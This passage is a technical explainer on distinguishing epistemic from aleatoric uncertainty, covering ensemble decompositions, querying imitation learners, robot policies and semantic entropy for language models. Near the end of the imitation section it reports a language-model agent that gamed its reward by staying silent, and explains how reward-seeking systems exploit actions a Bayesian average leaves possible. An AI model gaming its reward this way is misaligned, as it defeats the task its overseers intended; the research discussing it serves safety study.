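# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in trained neural networks

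## What do epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty mean for a trained network?

Researchers in statistics and machine learning divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) comes from real variation in the outcome and remains however much data the model sees. *Epistemic* uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge) comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could remove it. The distinction has a long history in probability and engineering, and it became popular in deep learning around 2017. By 2024, roughly one new preprint a day used one of the two words in its title or abstract, according to the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-Language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025).

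Suppose a predictor is given two coins, one that it knows is fair and one that has either two heads or two tails, without knowing which. It should assign a 50% probability to heads on the next toss of either coin. A single toss of the trick coin reveals the result of every later toss, but even a million tosses of the fair coin don't help predict the next one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make the same point in their survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well say 50-50, but looking the word up in a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

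If a system has to answer at once, the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may not matter, since a 50% chance of being wrong is equally bad either way. It matters when the system could instead decline to answer, collect more data, or (if it imitates a human) hand the decision back to the human. The 50% figure alone isn't enough to decide whether to do any of these. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes two agents who make the same prediction for a single coin toss. One thinks that every toss comes up heads with probability 2/3, while the other gives probability 2/3 to a coin that only lands heads and 1/3 to one that only lands tails.

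### Predictions, losses and posteriors

A trained classifier takes an input $x$ and returns a predictive distribution: a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for each possible answer $y$. Its *entropy* measures how evenly it spreads the probability,

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y),$$

which is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, or one bit. The *KL divergence* measures how far a distribution $q$ lies from a distribution $p$,

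$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

and it is zero only when the two are the same.

*Log-loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened, $-\log q(y)$. Classifiers and language models usually train to make it small. Suppose that answers to some input really occur with probabilities $p$, the true answer distribution. Then the average log-loss of a prediction $q$ is

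$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q(y)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

No predictor can achieve an expected loss below $H(p)$, and the KL term is the extra loss from predicting $q$ instead of $p$. This split is about as clean as any in the subject, but it requires knowing $p$, and most real inputs appear only once, with one answer.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the predictions to which a model assigns a 70% probability, 70% should come true. Calibration does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A predictor that assigns a 50% chance of heads to every coin is perfectly calibrated on a bag of fair coins, and also on a bag of trick coins in which half are two-headed and half are two-tailed.

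To represent ignorance, a Bayesian learner keeps many hypotheses. It starts with a prior probability $p(h)$ for each hypothesis $h$, and after seeing data $\mathcal{D}$ it holds a *posterior*, $p(h \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(h)\,p(\mathcal{D} \mid h)$. To predict, it averages over the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the *Bayesian model average*:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid \mathcal{D})\, dh.$$

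The width of the posterior reflects the learner's ignorance, but averaging predictions over the posterior loses this information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a learner that finds every bias of a coin equally plausible and a learner that is sure the coin is fair both assign probability 1/2 to heads.

For a neural network, a hypothesis is a setting of all the weights, and nobody can compute that integral for a network of useful size. The common workaround is to train the same network several times from different random starting points, average the outputs as $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$, and treat the $M$ trained networks, called an *ensemble*, as samples from the posterior, which is a strong assumption. Training takes a lot of compute, so $M$ is typically between five and ten, as Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in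 Machine Learning*.

### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to get two numbers out of an ensemble takes two lines of algebra. Because $\bar p$ is the average of the members,

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_y p_m(y)\log \bar p(y).$$

Now replace $\log \bar p$ by $\log p_m - \log(p_m/\bar p)$ and collect terms:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

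The epistemic term is the *mutual information* between the answer and the identity of the correct member, which is how much the answer would reveal, on average, about which member was right. With a full posterior, the sums over members become averages over hypotheses. A learner who found out which hypothesis was true would be left with only that hypothesis's own entropy, so the average of those entropies is labeled aleatoric and the rest of the total is labeled epistemic.

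Here is the split for two members and one toss, in nats:

| Members' probabilities of heads | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

All three ensembles have an average prediction of 0.5, so the total entropy is $\log 2 = 0.693$ in every row. In the middle row, each member has an entropy of $-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log 0.1 = 0.325$, and the remaining 0.368 comes from disagreement between members. The bottom row corresponds to the trick coin.

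*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits variance instead of entropy. The average of $p_m(1-p_m)$ is aleatoric, and the variance of $p_m$ across members is epistemic. For the members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.09 and 0.16, out of a total of 0.25. So 64% of the uncertainty is epistemic by this measure, compared with 53% by entropy. Both figures are valid, and the choice of loss determines which one applies. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the lowest expected loss under the predictor's beliefs, which is the entropy under log-loss and the variance under squared error.

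### Three quantities with one name

Mutual information measures the *spread of the posterior*. Other researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean the *distance from the prediction to the true answer distribution*, which is the KL term in the log-loss identity above. Others mean the *expected reduction in entropy from more data*, which is the entropy of the current prediction minus the entropy that would remain after training on unlimited further examples.

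These three quantities can differ even in a simple case. A learner that has never seen a certain coin and finds every bias equally plausible predicts heads with probability 0.5, and its mutual information is 0.193 nats. The other two quantities depend on the coin's actual bias.

| Case | Spread of the posterior | Distance to the truth | Reduction from unlimited tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biases plausible; the coin is in fact fair | 0.193 | 0 | 0 |
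| All biases plausible; the coin in fact has two heads | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Every member says 0.5 and can say nothing else; heads come up 90% of the time | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |

The learner is in the same state in the top two rows, so its mutual information is the same. Averaging the distance over the biases that the learner finds plausible also gives 0.193. For a learner with sensible beliefs, mutual information is therefore a best guess at the other two quantities, but it can be badly off for any particular coin. The bottom row is worse because the learner has ruled out the true bias from the start. Its members agree perfectly, and more tosses will not help.

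Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) describe both failures in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. A model with too little capacity can be wrong and still show a small posterior spread. Distance to the truth has the opposite fault: it can be tiny in a region with hardly any data, just because the model got lucky, and the learner has no way of knowing that it did. They propose to average the distance over every truth that remains plausible, using an ideal posterior $\Pi$ that comes from the real data-generating process and not from the model under test. Under log-loss, with $p_f$ for the answer distribution under a plausible truth $f$, $\bar p_\Pi$ for their average and $q$ for the model's prediction, epistemic uncertainty then becomes

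$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\Pi}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, \bar p_\Pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p_\Pi \,\|\, q).$$

The left-hand term is the uncertainty that even a perfect learner would have after seeing this data. The right-hand term, called the deployment gap, measures how far the model departs from the perfect learner. The definition is sensible, but $\Pi$ is known only in artificial problems, so the definition serves as a target for tests.

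Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to define epistemic uncertainty as the reduction in uncertainty that more data would bring. They argue that this reduction is defined only once someone specifies a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting the data. They also measured how well mutual information estimates it. Even in simple models, where inference was exact and unlimited data would recover the truth, the estimate was poor at small sample sizes because a learner with little data is bad at simulating unseen data. Mutual information still works better than entropy in active learning, where a model chooses which examples to have labelled. They attribute this to mutual information tracking what the next few labels will reveal about the model's parameters, which is easier to estimate than the long-run reduction.

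Whether more data reduces uncertainty also depends on which data is added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two regions and a hidden fair bit. All the training data comes from region 0, where the labels are coin flips independent of the bit. In region 1, the label equals the bit. For a prediction in region 1, the mutual information is $\log 2$ at every training set size, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the standard measure. But no amount of data from region 0 reduces it, so it cannot be epistemic by the textbook definition, even though a single label from region 1 would remove it.

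In a noisier version, the label in region 1 matches the bit only 90% of the time. The epistemic part is then 0.368 nats, the same as for the members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, and no amount of data from region 0 changes it either. Labels from region 1 reduce it quickly, and after ten of them it is at most 0.006 nats by Young's bound.

Young concludes that there are three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere removes. An obvious objection is that nobody ever meant "reducible by more of the same data" literally, and as a point about concepts this seems right. Young anticipates the objection and answers that the tools implement the literal meaning, whatever their designers believe. Some active-learning loops respond to a high epistemic score by sampling more from the usual distribution,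 and one popular estimator's formula makes epistemic uncertainty decay with sample size. The practical complaint still holds, because a single epistemic number cannot show whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

### Dependence on features and model class

If half of all annotators call a certain comment rude and half do not, the true answer distribution given the comment alone is 50/50, and no further training will sharpen it. If the input also includes the annotator's previous labels, the answer may become nearly predictable, because the variation that looked random came from differences between people. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a geometric example: two classes overlap along one axis but separate cleanly when a second feature is added. The extra feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, since a richer input takes more data to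 learn from.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict even a fair toss better than chance. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that "epistemic" and "aleatoric" have a clear meaning only inside a chosen model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that "aleatoric" therefore covers both variation that a given model cannot resolve and variation that is fundamental in the underlying theory.

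Extra information can also convert one kind of uncertainty into the other without changing the total. In an example from Young, a hidden bit and the answer are independent coin flips. Knowing the bit would not help predict the answer, so all the uncertainty about the answer is aleatoric. A sensor then reports whether the two match. The answer is still 50/50, but knowing the hidden bit would now reveal it, so all the uncertainty has become epistemic.

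Researchers also disagree about how the model class affects what counts as aleatoric. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a straight-line model of data that follows a curve, where even the best line leaves some error with infinite data. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model in the class cannot remove, which includes this error. Others define it as the variation in the data at each input, which excludes the error because a more flexible model would remove it. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a calibration method for ensembles, argues that the conflict disappears once the model class is expressive enough, and large neural networks can approximate practically any function. This seems a fair answer about what a network could represent, but training may stop well short of that. The argument also doesn't address the dependence on features, since no architecture can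 recover information that is missing from the input.

A chatbot's input changes during use. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user asking when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country. The uncertainty is irreducible given only the words so far, but the chatbot could reduce it by asking which country the user means. They report one view that the uncertainty is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions and aleatoric from then on. A recent survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly treats the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

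### Is the distinction itself confused?

Some critics think the problem is more than a matter of convention. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought on what the words mean and apply several of them to the trick coin. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among the plausible hypotheses, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be, because "always heads" and "always tails" disagree completely. If it is the number of remaining hypotheses, it is close to minimal, since there are only two. If it is distance from the training data, the answer depends on what else the learner has seen.

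Wimmer and colleagues use this to object to mutual information. A learner that knows nothing about a coin's bias gets 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 bits of aleatoric. A learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two trick coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, gets 1.00 bit of epistemic uncertainty, the maximum, although it knows more. They accept the arithmetic and conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. Using variance instead does not resolve this objection, because the variance of the bias is 1/12 for the first learner and 1/4 for the second.

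*JUCAL* gives the most practical defence, which is that both cases have very high epistemic uncertainty and it rarely matters in practice which of them scores higher. Common networks also tend to give extreme probabilities on inputs far from their training data, so when an ensemble splits between "surely yes" and "surely no", the cause is usually an unfamiliar input rather than evidence that the outcome is deterministic. On this view, the rival formulas give different values but mostly identify the same inputs as uncertain.

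That does not fully answer Bickford Smith and colleagues, who object that two words have to cover too many quantities. "Aleatoric" alone can refer to the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, the entropy a model's predictions would reach with infinite data, or the current average entropy of an ensemble's members. These can differ, and a method that estimates one well may estimate the others poorly. Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop the two words and name the specific quantities instead. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), a blog post, Kirchhof and colleagues keep both words as rough labels and ask only that researchers state each time which definition they mean.

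Much of the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be defended. Once we fix what goes into the input and what counts as an answer, there is a true answer distribution $p$ with a definite entropy, and a definite divergence between $p$ and the network's prediction. Neither depends on a prior or a choice of ensemble. It is much harder to defend treating the two numbers that an ensemble produces as measures of these quantities. The members' average entropy is only an estimate of $H(p)$, and it comes from the same learner whose ignorance is in question. Wimmer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a learner that has seen no data. Its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at the maximum. If epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty must add up to the total on a common scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, however noisy the world really is.

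## Why does an imitator that asks for help need to tell the two apart?

An imitation learner watches a demonstrator, usually a human, and learns to choose actions with the same probabilities. A *querying imitator* can also hand a decision back when it does not know what the demonstrator would do. When it predicts 50/50 between two actions, it can flip a coin and act if the demonstrator really picks each one half the time, but it should ask if it predicts 50/50 only because it has seen too little.

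Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, built an imitator around this difference. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, but their imitator has to work without restarts. One of their examples is a program that stands in for a sales representative and writes to potential clients. Such a program has to learn while it acts, and an early mistake, such as a bad email, may permanently damage the relationship with a client.

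### From a posterior to a query probability

The imitator starts with a list of demonstrator models. Each model $\pi$ gives a probability for every action $a$ after any history $h$, and has a prior weight $w(\pi)$. The posterior weight at step $t$ is

$$w_t(\pi) \propto w(\pi)\prod_{k\in Q_t}\pi(a_k \mid h_k),$$

where $Q_t$ is the set of earlier steps on which the demonstrator chose the action, $a_k$ is the action chosen at step $k$, and $h_k$ is the history before it. The product leaves out the imitator's own actions, since they are no evidence about the demonstrator.

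Next, the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the $n$-th one if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of the top $n$:

$$w_t(\pi_n) \ge \alpha\sum_{m\le n} w_t(\pi_m).$$

Suppose three models have weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A threshold of $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps two of them, and $\alpha = 0.005$ keeps all three. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator more cautious.

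For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a query:

$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi\ \text{kept}} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta_q(h) = 1-\sum_a \pi^i(a \mid h).$$

The table below covers two kept models and two actions, left and right. Its last column gives the mutual information, in nats, if the two models have equal weight.

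| Models' probabilities of left | Imitator goes left | Imitator goes right | Imitator asks | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.368 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in every row, but only disagreement between kept models triggers a query, however random the demonstrator is.

The imitator takes the minimum for safety. If the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the minimum can't exceed the true probability, so the imitator never does on its own what the demonstrator would never do. When it asks for help, the demonstrator chooses the action. Across both cases, any action is at most $1+\theta_q$ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

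### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on an imaginary travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She answers by intuition, saying yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1 depending on the client and the question. With 12 client-question pairs, there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible demonstrator models. Requests arrive in 3/8 of the time steps. A client quits once the recommendations are over a hundred times more likely under some wrong set of probabilities than under the right one, so a single "no" is enough when the right probability of "yes" is 1.

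With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. A run has about 12,288 requests, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of them.

A snapshot of one run at step 1,000 shows how cautious the rule is. The leading model for client 2 gives the answer "no, yes, no, yes" a probability of 0.222. A rival model with about one four-millionth of the leader's weight gives it 0.111, so the imitator uses 0.111. Across all sixteen possible answers, the snapshot's weights give a query probability of about 0.63 for that client's next request. The mutual information is under 0.0001 nats, because it weights models by their posterior probability and the leader has nearly all of it. The query rule therefore depends on finding any model worth keeping that disagrees, and a good estimate of average disagreement is not enough for that.

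### What the theorems promise

All the theorems assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models on the list. Under this assumption, the true model stays in the kept set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is its prior weight. For the travel agency with a uniform prior, the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most about 5 in a billion.

The probability of a query also shrinks to zero, because its cube, summed over all time steps, has a finite expected value. The imitator may still go on asking forever, but less and less often. As long as the true model remains in the kept set, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. An event that is unlikely enough when the demonstrator picks the actions stays unlikely when the imitator does, provided that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who picked an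 action.

These guarantees are very loose. For the travel agency, the bound on the summed cubes is about $2\times10^{50}$ in a run of 32,768 steps. The bound on unlikely events drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below $e^{-10^{16}}$, which in practice are events the demonstrator never causes. So the theorems show that the scheme works in principle, but the simulation is a better guide to how often the imitator asks for help. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on the prior weight disappointing and suggest a warm-up period of pure querying, which would usually raise the true model's weight before the imitator starts to act.

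They also admit that setting $\alpha$ means estimating the prior weight of an unknown model, and that in many settings no model on the list will match the demonstrator exactly. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the assumption of a matching model impractical, although much of imitation learning theory relies on it.

### Ensembles in place of the posterior

Nobody can run this imitator with a neural network for each of half a million hypotheses. Practical systems use a small ensemble, and roboticists were doing so before the theory appeared. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained five or ten small networks to copy an expert controller, and gave the expert control when the variance of their proposed actions was too high. (The expert also took over when the average proposal was too far from its own.)

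Each network proposed a single action instead of a distribution, and the method assumed an expert with mostly one way of doing things. That assumption matters when, for example, an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. Networks trained to minimise squared error would all learn the average, which is to drive into the obstacle, and with enough data they would agree on it.

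Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) added a separate reason to ask in *ThriftyDAgger*. Their robot calls a human if the ensemble disagrees or if another network predicts that the task will probably fail, with thresholds that depend on how much help the human is willing to give. They argue that disagreement alone misses moves that are familiar but delicate, such as bringing a fork close to someone's mouth. This seems right, and it means even perfect knowledge of what the demonstrator would do isn't enough. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still lists the method among current approaches and notes that it depends on accurate estimates of both disagreement and the chance of failure.

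The same idea now applies to large robot policies that take camera images and plain-language instructions. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned two copies of a policy and used their disagreement to choose which human demonstrations to request. They did not use the entropy of a single policy's actions because it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. On three tasks with a real robot, the average success rate rose from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations.

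### Asking wherever the human is random

Suppose an engineer has a single network ask for help whenever its prediction has high entropy. Judging by the leading models in the snapshot, even perfect predictions have an entropy of at least 1.27 nats for every client in the travel agency. An imitator that asks above 1 nat would therefore ask for help on all of the roughly 12,288 requests, about 25 times as many as the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, and more data would never reduce that number.

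This error costs time. It doesn't make the imitator's behaviour any worse, since an imitator that always asks reproduces the demonstrator perfectly.

*Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) measured how a teacher's randomness affects how often an agent asks for help. Agents learned to find their way through photographed houses from written instructions, and could ask a simulated teacher which way to go. One teacher always gave the same answer in a given place, and another picked at random among acceptable answers. An agent that asked when its total uncertainty about the next action was high asked on 27.1% of steps with the consistent teacher and 39.0% with the random one. A variant that used only the estimated randomness of the individual teachers asked on 30.5% and 38.9% of steps. The first agent's extra questions barely improved its success rate, which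 was 29.6% with the consistent teacher and 29.8% with the random one.

Estimating epistemic uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. The same researchers tried it by sampling, in a small grid world with two teachers who were each consistent but disagreed with each other. With few samples, the estimate rose during training because the sampling error grew as the agent learned how much the teachers differed. With 50 samples, it fell, as it should. The researchers preferred to have the agent predict whether it would make progress without help, instead of using uncertainty. The query rate was then 27.8% with the consistent teacher and 29.6% with the random one, but this method requires teachers who can report the distance to the goal.

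Wasted queries can become a safety problem if help is limited. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds so that only a chosen share of past situations exceeds them. If the score were also high wherever the human is inconsistent, those situations would use up part of the quota, and the robot would act alone in some unfamiliar situations.

A common kind of test also misses this error. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, point out that a model allowed to decline inputs can improve its record on the rest by declining ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. They instead handed uncertain situations to a stronger robot policy and measured how much success improved. If the outcome is random for both policies, the handover brings no expected gain, so an uncertainty score gets less credit for detecting randomness. They say this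 reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Acting where it should ask

The opposite error is an ensemble whose models agree too much. Suppose that two models should assign an action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but assign 0.6 and 0.4 instead. The query probability drops from 0.8 to 0.2, and the imitator takes each action on its own with probability 0.4. If the demonstrator's real probability for one of these actions is 0.1, the imitator takes it 42% of the time, counting queries, compared with 18% under the correct models. If the demonstrator would never take the action, the imitator takes it 40% of the time, compared with at most 10% under the correct models.

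An imitator that mistakes epistemic uncertainty for aleatoric is less safe, since it doesn't ask for help when it should. It may not recover from this error, because only the demonstrator's choices update its posterior, and an imitator that doesn't ask gets no evidence that it should have asked. If the environment never restarts, a single wrong action may do permanent harm.

There is good reason to expect too much agreement. Keller and colleagues note that the members of an ensemble often converge to similar functions, and Römer and colleagues report that large robot policies tend to carry out erratic actions confidently in unfamiliar scenes. Römer and colleagues also used disagreement between their two copies as an alarm for failures. The alarm was right in 81% of the runs that succeeded. The average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures was 72%, which implies that it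 caught about 63% of the failures. It did better than the alternatives they tested, but a robot that relied on it would still get no warning of more than a third of its failures. Some of the failures it missed may have had nothing to do with ignorance.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why averaging the models instead of taking the minimum is also unsafe. A Bayesian average has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because the data don't yet rule them out. A system searching for high reward can seek out those actions while staying close to the average.

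Researchers trained a language-model agent to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive replies from a simulated student and limiting how far it could drift from the original model's predictions. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Real teachers rarely stay silent, but the original model still assigned some probability to it.

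The 2024 paper recommends the minimum rule for such systems and describes how to approximate it tractably as an open question. It presents ensembles as a possible step, but expresses reluctance to endorse them where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover every relevant part of the posterior.

The travel agency example shows how demanding that condition is. The rival model that halved one of the imitator's probabilities had one four-millionth of the leading model's weight. A set of ten perfect samples from the posterior would include a model with that weight about once in 400,000 attempts. Leaving it out is harmless for restaurant recommendations, since the leading model was almost certainly right. It would matter if the missing model were the only one in which the demonstrator refuses to take a disastrous action.

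## Can the two be told apart from the variety of a model's answers?

Training even five copies of a large language model usually takes too much compute, but asking one model the same question many times takes little. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and picks each token at random according to the probabilities it predicts, so repeated answers can differ. Sampling methods use the variety of these answers as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

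### From ten answers to one number

The best-known measure is *semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and an entropy over strings would count the difference as uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues therefore first group the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if a second language model classifies each as implying the other in the context of the question. A group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities.

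Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also describe a simpler version that uses the share of the samples in each group. One of their questions asks for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Models sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that ten answers to this question come out as follows:

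| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Some other protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same protein. If all ten were worded differently and were not grouped by meaning, the entropy would be $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, the maximum for ten samples.

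The measured variety depends on how the answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service had launched, and some answers gave the year while others gave the exact date. The method put these in separate groups, which produced a false positive. Ten samples can also miss real variety, since a model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will still produce ten identical answers in about 35% of attempts.

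Other sampling methods replace the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes one that averages the dissimilarity between pairs of answers. Another builds a graph of similarities and uses its eigenvalues to compute a score that equals the number of groups when the groups are perfectly separate. A third rewords the question five times before collecting answers. All of them measure how much the answers vary.

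Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty the variety of a model's answers reflects. Farquhar and colleagues write that they do not distinguish the two. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as aleatoric. In *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025) have the model check its answers, then use the entropy of the checked answers as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

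### What a high or low score can mean

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example of variety that comes from ignorance. A language model was asked for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Ten attempts might well produce ten dates. Ten requests for a good restaurant in Paris might also produce ten names, and the semantic entropy would be 2.30 nats in both cases. But people's answers to the restaurant question would vary too, and if the model's answers vary in the same proportions as theirs, it has nothing left to learn about how people answer.

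A low score is just as hard to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not catch errors a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. *HACK* (2025) found models that gave such false answers with low semantic entropy. The score can also be low when a question has many good answers, because a model asked to suggest a restaurant may name the same one nearly every time when people would name ten.

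The table below compares semantic entropy with epistemic uncertainty, which *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) defines as the distance to the true answer distribution.

| Question | True answers | Model's probabilities | Semantic entropy | Distance to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Ten, equally common | 0.1 for each | 2.30 | 0 |
| Birth date | One | 0.1 for each of ten dates, including the right one | 2.30 | 2.30 |
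| Restaurant | Ten, equally common | 0.91 for one, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| Capital of France | One | 0.99 for the right answer, 0.01 for a wrong one | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Common misconception | One | 0.99 for a wrong answer, 0.01 for the right one | 0.06 | 4.61 |

Semantic entropy nevertheless does well in many published tests, and Tomov and colleagues explain why. The usual test questions have one right answer, so the true answer distribution has zero entropy and the distance to it is $-\log p(\text{right answer})$. In the sotorasib example, no answer has a probability above 0.6, so the distance is at least $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ nats whichever answer is right. When there is a single right answer, high entropy always means a substantial epistemic error.

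Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the model being good on average. Suppose a model assigns its top answer a probability of at least 95% on half of all questions, and its average log-loss is 0.3 nats. When one of these confident answers is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most 5%, so the loss is at least $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ nats. An average of 0.3 allows a loss that large on at most 10% of all questions, so at most 20% of the confident answers are wrong.

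Both guarantees disappear when a question has several right answers, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Standard tests of uncertainty scores do not reveal this. Kang and colleagues explain that these tests check whether a high score predicts a wrong answer, which targets epistemic uncertainty. When Tomov and colleagues tested the methods on ambiguous questions instead, most did little better than chance.

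### Why the prediction alone is not enough

Tomov and colleagues also prove that no other formula applied to the same prediction can fix the problem. Suppose a question has $K$ possible answers and the model predicts the distribution $p$. If the true answer distribution is also $p$, the epistemic error is zero. Now take the answer to which the model gives the lowest probability, $p_{\min}$. This cannot exceed $1/K$, because the $K$ probabilities add up to 1. If that answer is in fact always the right one, the epistemic error is

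$$-\log p_{\min} \ge \log K.$$

The model's prediction $p$ is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it is the same too. With ten possible answers, the error could be zero or at least 2.30 nats. Even unlimited samples from the model would reveal only $p$.

A similar argument applies to ensembles. If each member assigns all its probability to a different answer, the mutual information is as high as it can be. But the ensemble's average prediction is exactly right if the true answers are evenly spread over those same possibilities.

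The proof is correct, but it is weaker than it looks because it puts no limits on what the truth could be. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 97%, we can still imagine a world in which the capital of France is Rome. The same reasoning would rule out even a score computed from all of the model's weights, since we can always change the truth without changing the model. In practice, models learn from data about the world, which makes some truths far more plausible than others. A stronger argument would have to show that the training data looks the same whether the outcome is random or merely unknown.

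### Ambiguous X-rays and clear ones

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give such an argument in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Suppose a network predicts from X-ray scans whether a bone will need a cast. It predicts 50% for a large group of scans that it cannot tell apart. Each scan appears once in the data, with one label.

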